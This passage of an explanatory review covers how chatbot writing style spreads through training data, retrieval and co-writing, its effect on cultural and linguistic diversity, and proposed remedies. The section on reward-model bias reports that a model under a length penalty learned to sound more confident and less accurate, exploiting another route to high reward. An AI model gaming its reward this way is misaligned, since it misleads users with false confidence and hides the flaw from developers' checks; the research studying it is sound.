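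Niklaus and colleagues attribute Qwen's poor result to "template collapse", meaning that its rewrites were too similar. In the same sample, 115 of Qwen's texts began with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Across prompts and models, rigid formatting correlated modestly with lower scores (−0.29). SmolLM2's post-training also included rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

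Original web text was still necessary. When the new model trained only on text rewritten as tutorials, its average score fell from 14.3 to 12.3. The losses were mainly on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible continuation of a short description. Niklaus and colleagues link these losses to the reduced linguistic variety of rewritten text. Even so, scores peaked when 60 to 80 per cent of the tokens were synthetic, so a developer who cared only about these scores would have a model write more than half the corpus. The team has since used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

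In this route, text by instruction-tuned models goes into pretraining without being published first. A base model trained on it would very probably pick up some of the rewriting model's habits. But the experiments measured test scores, not style, and a model trained on tables and maths problems might learn a different style from one trained on chatbot essays.

Olmo 3 shows how a developer combines such data with ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the main phase of pretraining and added it in a later 100-billion-token phase called midtraining. About 57 per cent of that phase comes from sources that they label synthetic, including web mathematics rewritten by Qwen 3, Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini turned into quiz questions, and Flan, which repackages older datasets as instructions. The team rejected four types of rewritten text from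 Nemotron-CC because they performed worse than natural pages.

The synthetic tokens from midtraining make up less than 1 per cent of the text in the first two phases. However, midtraining as a whole raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. A small amount of text late in training can evidently change a model's behaviour, so its share of the corpus may be a poor guide to its influence on style.

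### Example answers by other models

Post-training exposes a new model to other chatbots' answers most directly, because it trains the model to reproduce them. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 has learned from at least five other models. It started from the Think version, which had learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of the Instruct version's own roughly 2.2 million training examples.

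Even the RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT, were subject to this influence. Their midtraining data included 1.1 billion tokens of instruction data from Tülu 3, an earlier assistant. It also included reasoning generated by models such as QwQ and Gemini.

In the earlier summary experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, the models copied their teacher's stock opening. This is direct evidence that style passes from teacher to student, because the researchers knew which model had written the examples and could check for its habits in the new models. Although copying in general is well established and Olmo 3's teachers are known, nobody has traced particular words or constructions back to them, so each teacher's contribution to Olmo 3's style has not been established.

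### Retrieval while answering

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, which is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search tool finds documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question, so an AI-written page can influence an answer as soon as a search engine lists it, with no new training.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when a model keeps retrieving pages based on its own answers. Both work for Graphite, the marketing agency that estimated the AI share of new articles. They used 1,019 questions without a single correct answer, such as which Twitch streamers are best or how to improve a personal brand. For each question, they collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited, then repeated the following steps:

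1. A model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic answers the question ten times using the pages.
2. The model expands one or more of these answers into online articles.
3. The articles replace some of the original pages or compete with them, and the next round begins.

The simulation had three versions. In the first, the new articles replaced all the original pages at once. In the second, they replaced one page per round. In the third, they joined a growing pool, and a search tool selected which passages the model saw.

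Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6 per cent) collapsed to essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22 to 89 per cent. When asked about Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 initially named some in every answer and others in only a few. After five rounds of replacing one page at a time, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Repeated runs of the same question ended with different streamers, so chance partly decides which names remain.

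A single article based on the model's own answer could start the process. Druck and Smith found that the models cited such articles more often than the original pages, even after controlling for quality. They suggest that a model tends to select its own answer in its own style, though this doesn't separate the effect of style from that of content. In a control test without articles written by the model, the answers did not collapse.

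The simulations probably exaggerate the risk on the real web. In two of the three versions, the model always receives the new articles, even when a search engine would not have found them. None of the versions adds new human writing, which would keep competing with those articles for a place in the model's input. The experiment also measured whether answers had the same content, not whether they used chatbot style. Because retrieval doesn't change the model itself, retrieving different pages could make its answers varied again.

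Developers' training choices partly determine how often real search tools return AI-written pages. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports tests of retrievers, the models that select documents for a query. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human text, the retriever Contriever scored +96.4 after training on human passages and −49.7 after training on machine-written versions of the same collection. A search company could therefore make AI-written pages more prominent by training its retriever on the current web without checking for AI text, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

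## How does a shared chatbot style affect cultural and linguistic diversity?

Writing can vary between individuals, between cultures that share a language, and between languages. Each kind of diversity can fall without the others. Suppose office workers in Delhi usually open emails to their managers formally, while those in Chicago use first names. A chatbot could make all the Delhi emails alike and all the Chicago emails alike without reducing the difference between the cities. It could also give both cities the same mixture of openings, which would remove the cultural difference while individuals varied as much as before. Neither change would affect how many people in Delhi write to their managers in Hindi.

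Most of the evidence concerns individuals, and the best of it comes from co-writing experiments, in which researchers control who writes with a chatbot and how.

### Essays and stories written with a chatbot

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT. The researchers then had a chatbot summarise each essay as a list of key points so they could compare the essays' content.

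| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Unique key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Unique five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those people wrote alone. Writers accepted about 70 per cent of the suggestions from each model, and each model supplied about a third of the text, so heavier use can't explain the difference. The writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before, and the loss of diversity came from the text InstructGPT added. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output, although InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning.

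In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories with no help, with one story idea from GPT-4, or with up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most.

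The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the average story in the same group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the range of scores among the unaided stories. Later papers sometimes quote these percentages as increases in similarity itself, which overstates the effect.

### Replications and a problem with measurement

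Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed the same stories with three other embedding models. All three showed the increase in similarity with one idea, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 in the original. Part of the increase may reflect length, since the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 per cent longer. When Liu and Shu controlled for length in the embedding model they examined, the effect fell to 0.21 standard deviations (*p* = 0.06).

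Text length is a bigger problem for studies that compare texts from before and after ChatGPT. Liu had found in an earlier analysis of Reddit comments that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed far less. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real similarity in content. The random comments still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups.

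Liu and Shu think the Change.org study by Corpus and colleagues may have the same problem. Access to the site's AI tool also made petitions much longer, so the rise in similarity may be partly due to length. Only a reanalysis of the petitions could show how much of the rise length explains.

The size of the effect also depends on the ideas the chatbot offers. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the story experiment with 97 writers, but took the ideas from ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes. Similarity between the stories did not rise significantly. This is only weak evidence that the effect disappeared, because a standard test with 97 writers spread evenly over the original three conditions would miss an effect of the original size about four times in ten. But the ideas themselves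 were clearly more varied, with an average similarity of 82.9 between ideas from different personas, compared with 91.0 between ideas from the original prompt.

Diversity also fell in most other experiments. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, puts the average reduction at 0.86 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.40 to 1.33, but this estimate combines only six results. The most extreme case in *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, is a brainstorming task about toys in which only 6 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those produced without it.

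### Supplying ideas and polishing sentences

Writers lose more variety when a chatbot plans the work than when it only carries out their plans. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and another with ChatGPT the next day. They randomly assigned each student one of three ways of working with ChatGPT.

| Division of work | Average similarity between stories |
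|---|---|
| Student alone, first day | 0.647 |
| Student planned, ChatGPT drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Both worked on every stage | 0.743 |
| ChatGPT planned and wrote, student approved | 0.779 |

Every student wrote alone first, so the comparison with unaided writing is less reliable than the comparison between the three ways of using ChatGPT. Raters also gave lower marks to the stories that ChatGPT had planned.

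Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found a similar pattern in stories that went through six stages of planning, writing and revision. Stories by AI alone were rated more creative than stories by people alone but were less varied. Putting one person in charge of the planning increased variety without lowering the ratings, even though AI did everything afterwards. A human reviser also increased variety but lowered the ratings.

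*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared native English speakers with people who learned English as a second language. Participants produced metaphors and short explanations of them. Some worked alone, some got both from a chatbot, and some thought of their own metaphor and had the chatbot help explain it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so lower figures mean more variety.

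| Condition | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with the explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, second-language writers produced more varied metaphors than first-language writers. When the chatbot suggested metaphors, both groups' metaphors became less varied, and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. When the chatbot helped with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as unaided ones, but the metaphors and explanations taken together were also significantly more alike than those written without help. Dong and Yakura conclude that polishing preserves people's ideas but pushes their wording towards a common style.

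### Indian and American writers

Individual writers can become more alike without the differences between cultures shrinking. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested for both effects with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Of these, the Indian participants took about 53 per cent of their text from the suggestions and the Americans 42 per cent.

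The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Similarity also rose within each country, but the effect was larger between countries (0.44 standard deviations) than among Indians (0.26) or Americans (0.33). This suggests that the two groups moved closer together, beyond the general increase in similarity. The Indian texts moved further towards unaided American writing than the American texts did towards unaided Indian writing.

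Agarwal and colleagues treated every pair of texts as a separate observation, although each text appeared in about 30 pairs, so their *p*-values are too low. As a second kind of evidence, a classifier identified the writer's country 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. On the emails, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55 per cent on the AI-assisted emails, so little recognisable difference remained. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

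The content also changed. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali. A text written with AI called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and pizza or sushi for a food. None of the 24 Indians writing without AI chose sushi, but three of the 36 writing with AI did. These numbers are too small to show that tastes changed, and the experiment covered only two countries and one model.

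### Can instructions restore other perspectives?

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training on one set of values makes the default harder to override. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The answers reflect opposite ends of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism.

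They trained each model to favour one end of a dimension, then tested it on new questions. They call it "default collapse" when a model almost always takes one perspective if the prompt doesn't specify any. "Steerability" is the model's ability to take a different one on request. They counted a question as steerable only if the model followed instructions towards both ends. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over training in both directions.

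| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After extra training to recognise both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After the one-sided training, the model gave the same answer for almost every perspective described in the prompt. It had also largely lost the ability to tell which answer matched which perspective. When Dierking and colleagues trained it to match answers with perspectives, it could again do this and vary its own answers by perspective. Its default mostly stayed the same, so a one-sided default and poor steerability are separate problems.

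Preference tuning had similar effects. When the reward models were based on simulated raters who split 75 to 25, strongly tuned models gave the majority's answer by default 93 per cent of the time, about the same as with unanimous raters (92 per cent). With a 55 to 45 split, the figure was 70 per cent. These figures are less certain than those for SFT, because the tuned models often assigned less than half their probability to the two answers on offer.

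The experiment exaggerates what happens to real assistants, whose training data don't all favour one side. The loss was much smaller when the model could answer in its own words. On a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested perspective and 4 is neutral, answers on the side opposed by training fell from 6.3 to 5.1. Dierking and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, and GPT-4.1 mini, for example, was already a finished assistant, so the results don't show how a tuned model would compare with a true base model. Their prompts described a perspective without giving example answers, so they didn't test whether examples could steer a tuned model better.

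Dong and Yakura asked three finished assistants to write as their real participants, giving them each person's background, including age, education and first language. Even the most varied, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced only 75 per cent as much variety as the people who wrote without AI.

### Variety between languages

There is much less evidence about diversity between languages. Chatbots shifted style much further in Czech than in English, and many of the words they overuse have similar meanings across the 34 languages in Juzek's news study. Both findings suggest that writing in different languages could become more alike in some ways, but neither shows that people are abandoning any language.

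Chatbots could lead people to use English more if they write it better than, say, Czech, or give people less reason to leave their own language if they translate well. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of 228 second-language writers chose to work with the chatbot in their own language and have the result translated. These writers' metaphors tended to be the most varied, although the evidence for this was only suggestive. Because the participants had signed up for an English writing task, their choices are a poor guide to what other people would choose.

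### Second-language writers and standard English

Second-language writers have much to gain from a tool that produces fluent formal English, because editors and employers often reward this register and learning it takes years. The Indian participants in the autocomplete experiment finished 35 per cent faster with AI. Kobak and colleagues measured excess vocabulary in biomedical abstracts and found it about four times as common in those from South Korea as in those from Britain, which suggests that researchers who write in a second language use chatbots heavily. Without a chatbot, these researchers may have to pay an editor or may have their papers rejected.

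Writing has also become more standard before. In a preface from 1490, the printer William Caxton described a merchant in Kent who asked for "eggs" from a woman who knew them only as "eyren". A printer had to choose one form for all his readers, and over the next two centuries English spelling became much more uniform. Authors still found new things to say, and readers could understand books from further away. Schools spread standard languages more forcefully. In nineteenth-century France, teachers often punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan. Learning French opened careers to some people, but enforcing it this way helped push out other languages.

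Unlike print, chatbots can supply whole sentences and ideas as well as spelling. The comparison with print therefore fits better when people use a chatbot to polish a text they have already planned than when they rely on it for the content.

### People who already write like chatbots

Some people wrote in a similar style before chatbots existed. One of the published essays in Freeburg's study used em dashes more often than any of the models did on average. Academics have long used many nominalizations. Chatbots' use of "delve" may come from the dialects of raters in countries such as Nigeria, though this is unproven. If it does, speakers there could be suspected of using a chatbot when they use a word from their own dialect.

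Small error rates add up for people whose writing is checked repeatedly. Suppose a student submits 40 essays during a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts and its errors are independent, the student has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.08 per cent, the rate for the commercial detector in the newspaper study, the chance is 3 per cent.

Errors on one person's essays are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on how that person writes. If all the false alarms in the first case fell on one student in 20, each of those students would have about eight of their 40 essays flagged, and the other students would have none. Detectors that look for predictable text could wrongly flag second-language writers especially often, since people with a smaller vocabulary may rely more on common phrases. An average error rate does not show whether some groups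 are wrongly flagged more often, so a fair test would report the rate for each group.

Fear of being suspected of using a chatbot can also reduce variety. Some writers now avoid words associated with chatbots, and podcasters now use "delve" less than expected. A person who gives up dashes for this reason loses part of their personal style, even without using a chatbot.

### The argument that homogenization harms culture

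The case for cultural harm combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chatbots' answers vary less than people's | Strong for stories, ideas and essays |
| People who write with chatbots produce more similar texts | Good for short tasks, especially when the chatbot supplies the ideas |
| The effect occurs in everyday writing and lasts | Partial, with no long-term experiments |
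| It reduces differences between cultures | One experiment in two countries |
| The lost differences are valuable and nothing replaces them | Largely a value judgement |
| The loss outweighs the benefits to writers | Not measured |

The first premise also holds outside fiction. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that chatbots' feedback on student essays was 27 to 50 per cent more uniform than human feedback. The chatbots made the common kinds of comment more often than humans did and were less likely to ask students to connect ideas across an essay.

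The third premise is harder to establish, because most of the experiments last a single session. With practice, people might learn to reject typical suggestions, or they might come to rely on them more. Even in the short autocomplete experiment, participants accepted 9.2 per cent of suggestions at the beginning of each text and 15.9 per cent towards the end, although the suggestions may have improved as the model had more text to work with.

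People can accept all the data and still disagree about the fifth premise. Dong and Yakura cite studies in which scientific teams that were diverse in gender, ethnicity and location produced more original work. They attribute this benefit to differences in values and ways of thinking, so the studies give little reason to expect that science would suffer if everyone's sentences had the same rhythm. But someone who values a family's own way of describing Diwali may see the disappearance of that description as a loss in itself, whatever the effect on innovation.

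Doshi and Hauser explain why letting writers choose whether to accept a chatbot's suggestions may not protect diversity. Each writer gets a better story by using the chatbot, but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Individual writers therefore have little reason to stop using it, even if they would all prefer a more varied collection.

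## Can stylistic narrowing be prevented or undone?

Individual writers have little reason to give up a useful chatbot, so most proposed remedies change the prompt, the model or the training data. Some widen the range of what a model writes, but others only replace one default with another, as when a model stops naming every heroine Elara and names them all Elowen.

### Asking for several answers at once

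The easiest remedy to apply is a prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, call it verbalized sampling. The user asks the model to sample five responses at random and give a probability for each. The user can also restrict the model to responses with a probability below 0.10.

One explanation for why asking for several responses with their probabilities increases variety is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request. It answers "Tell me a joke about coffee" with one familiar joke, but answers a request for several jokes with their probabilities with a range of different jokes. When asked for US states with their probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus. When asked directly for a state, it kept naming California and Texas.

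By a measure of meaning, verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities mattered more.

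Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 70B through its training. After DPO, the model kept 23.8 per cent of the base model's variety in poems with direct prompting and 66.8 per cent with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the lost variety, which means that much of it was still in the model.

Verbalized sampling mostly increases variety in content. Asked to continue "Without a goodbye", one model began three stories with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email, a dying star and a disc jockey's collapse. In simulated conversations about donating to charity, replies produced with this method were nearly as varied in wording as people's, but they still had a higher reading level.

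Verbalized sampling uses more tokens and time than a single answer, and smaller models and some newer ones sometimes write worse with it. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared it with a method that gives the model a different creative prompt each time. Verbalized sampling produced more variety on all four models, but a judge's quality score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Combining the two methods gave the best scores on measures that reward both variety and quality.

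Verbalized sampling also helps little when a question has a list of correct answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers to simple questions when a plain prompt asked for all of them and the researchers allowed up to 100. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, it covered 77.6 per cent.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the prompt also increased measured variety across 12 topics and 15 models, but did not establish how the rewordings affected quality. Users can't always raise the temperature. For example, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 don't let them change it in thinking mode.

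### Editing a style inside the model

A developer with access to a model's weights can change its style without retraining it. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, gave a model 10,000 instructions twice, once normally and once with a prompt asking for a style such as pessimism. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes on, and averaged the difference between the two runs. Scaled to length 1, this average gives a style direction, *r*. They then changed the matrices *W* that write to the activations:

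*W*_new = *W* ± *α* × *r r*ᵀ*W*

The term *r r*ᵀ*W* is the part of a matrix's output that lies along the style direction. Adding it with *α* = 1.2 makes that part 2.2 times as large, and subtracting it with *α* = 1 removes it.

Across eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap, the edited Llama 3 8B followed the intended style in 95 per cent of its answers. With a simple system prompt, the figure was 99 per cent and the quality score was higher (7.62 out of 10, compared with 7.13). Editing was better at combining styles. It produced a style that was both pessimistic and poetic 95 per cent of the time, while system prompts produced mixed styles 75 per cent of the time.

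This edit mainly replaces one default style with another, because it changes every answer in the same direction. Removing a direction also removes any variation along it. A developer might extract a direction from the difference between chatbot and human prose and subtract it, but while that could bring the average answer closer to human writing, it would not make the answers less alike. Switching between many directions from one answer to the next might widen the range, but Xu and Sheng measured style, quality, safety and toxicity, not variety.

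### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

The usual KL penalty gives the same weight to two different aims, keeping answers varied and keeping them close to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximises:

average reward + *α* × entropy − *β* × cross-entropy with the reference model

Here *α* is the weight on variety, and is unrelated to the *α* in the previous formula. When *α* equals *β*, the method is the same as ordinary RLHF or DPO. If a share *p* of raters prefers an answer *y*, its probability after training is proportional to:

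π_ref(*y*)^(*β*/*α*) × *p*^(1/*α*)

The table applies this to a choice between two words with *β* = 0.1. In the first two columns of results, the reference model uses both words equally often.

| *α* | 80% of raters prefer the word | 52.4% prefer it | No preference, but the reference model uses it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 99.9999% | 72% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 62% | 19% |
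| 0.5 | 94% | 55% | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 52.4% | 43% |

A higher *α* stops training from amplifying small preferences, so it limits both the shift in average style and the loss of variety. The last column shows a side effect of the method, which is that it flattens the reference model's own probability distribution. A word people rarely use could therefore become common even though no rater preferred it.

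This may be one reason why quality falls at high settings. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in raters' choices, which ordinary tuning helps filter out, is another. They got the best results well below *α* = 1.

Raising the temperature of a DPO model also increases variety, but it flattens the probabilities for each token separately. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of being nonsense, 87 per cent of 200-token answers would contain at least one nonsense token. Soft Preference Learning in effect flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so the best answers remain the most likely.

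In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with a raised temperature, across all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. On hard school mathematics problems, where the model had 128 attempts, it beat standard DPO by 10 per cent. Standard DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where one good approach is enough. The variety measures covered meaning, opinions and content, so the effect on grammar and register remains to be measured.

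### Rewarding unusual answers

Developers can also keep the usual DPO objective and change the preference pairs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes an earlier method, Diverse Preference Optimization, that selects these pairs by rarity as well as quality. For instance, the chosen answer might be a good story unlike the model's others, and the rejected answer might be a mediocre one on a subject the model often uses, such as a lighthouse keeper. Training on such pairs would discourage the model's habits instead of strengthening them.

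Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a finding that common diversity measures give short texts higher scores, so a developer who rewarded diversity directly might get shorter stories instead of more varied ones.

Two 2026 methods report more variety with little or no loss of quality:

- *CreativeInstruct* (2026) adds tags to its instruction-tuning examples that mark the start and end of creativity. Its models wrote stories that differed more in meaning and structure than those of the standard instruction-tuned models, and generally stayed competitive on coherence and fluency.
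- *PRISM* (2026), which has nothing to do with the collection of questions of the same name, trains on curated data with added noise. Without the noise, quality fell by 6 to 9 points out of 100. A rival method, GEM, reached up to 1.3 points more diversity on Qwen models but lost 1.6 to 6.4 points of quality.

*PRISM* used language models to score quality. If such judges give higher scores to text in the chatbot register, a model could score well by writing more varied stories that are still in that register.

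### Fine-tuning towards a human level of variety

A model's answers can vary too much as well as too little, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) compares a model with the people it is supposed to imitate. It uses the collision ratio, which is the probability that two of the model's answers to the same question match, divided by the same probability for people. If people choose three options 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, their probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If the model chooses them 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time, its probability is 0.665, and the collision ratio is 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and one below 1 means they vary too much.

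The paper proves that the gap between the two probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If two people's answers match 25 per cent of the time and the divergence is 0.01, two of the model's answers must match between 15 and 35 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning that brings a model close enough to the human distribution therefore also brings its variety close to the human level.

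The researchers tested this by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth started close to 1, but fine-tuning on a small number of examples made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two programs were instead of counting exact matches. Two models started out more varied than humans and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

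This is the clearest evidence that further training can undo narrowing in a finished assistant, although it comes from multiple-choice answers and computer code. Prose is harder because a text can vary in many ways at once. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model favours the same options as people do. A model that chose the three options 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time would match the human level of variety exactly but reverse the popularity of the first and last. Anyone applying the method to prose would have to check the average style separately and collect thousands of texts written by people.

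### Correcting one bias in a reward model

If reward models give higher scores to long answers or jargon, developers can try to remove that bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how such attempts can go wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and, for every 100 tokens in an answer, subtracted a penalty from the reward.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
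|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the problem. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have thought the correction had worked.

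This happens because features of answers are correlated. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score a confident tone highly. When one easy way to raise the reward is removed, training relies more on another. A length penalty might also favour dense, noun-heavy sentences, although Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure grammar.

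Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but an assistant trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot tell from any score on the fixed set whether a bias has been removed or has moved, even if they know the true quality of every answer.

They also re-tested a published correction that had nearly eliminated the overall correlation between reward and length, reducing its average strength from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than it had been before.

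A survey of 30 published corrections to reward models found that none came with enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. It recommends using the corrected reward model to train an assistant or select its answers, then measuring the answers' length, confidence and flattery as well as their quality.

### Banning a model's favourite names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same kind of substitution with a single habit. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen characters had the same name. They split this probability into collisions between names the model already favoured and collisions between other names. For the English stories, the table also gives the share of characters whose first names appear in an official US list.

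| Method | Shared a known favourite | Shared another name | Real first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favourite names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model reviews names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

After the ban, Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. Under the same ban, a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases used Fitzwilliam instead. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect.

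Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that bans displace the repetition without removing it. Their own figures are more favourable, with the total probability of a shared name falling from 7.3 to 1.6 per cent. The ban widened the range of names, though partly by adding names that hardly anyone has.

Speculative naming, their own method, works in three steps:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names.
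2. It suggests five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling.
3. A program keeps count of earlier names and picks the most probable set without an overused one.

Without the count, the method reduced shared names by 89 per cent, but "Elara" was still the most common name across one model's 209 stories. Adding the count raised the reduction to 95 per cent. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally.

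Whether more varied names lead to more varied plots is still unknown. In the main experiment, Mozo Quesada and colleagues used prompts that listed five things to include. Without that list, the stories became more alike, and an instruction to avoid clichéd names made almost no difference. The researchers did not test speculative naming without the list. Removing the best-known signs of chatbot writing one by one may make the writing harder to recognise without making it much more varied.

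### Keeping human text in the training data

Continuing to include human text in training data limits how far style can narrow over successive models. But human text is hard to identify on the web, where chatbots write a growing share of the pages.

The simplest way to keep ChatGPT's writing out of training data is to use only web pages archived before its release, in October 2022 or earlier. A model trained only on those pages would lack information about later events and about four years of change in human language. Older text is useful as part of a corpus, but it can't replace new human writing.

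Newer pages could carry labels that record how their text was made. A developer could leave out pages labelled as AI-generated, or keep them with their labels so that the model learns chatbot prose as one register among many. But people can copy text without its label, and many have little reason to add one. American newspapers, for instance, rarely disclose their use of AI. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, and a label such as "AI-assisted" could mean that AI fixed the punctuation or that it wrote the whole draft.

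Detectors can be used to filter training data without anyone's cooperation. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of human pages, the rate for Open Pangram on pages from before 2022. Filtering would remove 192 AI pages and 34 human ones, reducing the AI share from 24 to about 6 per cent.

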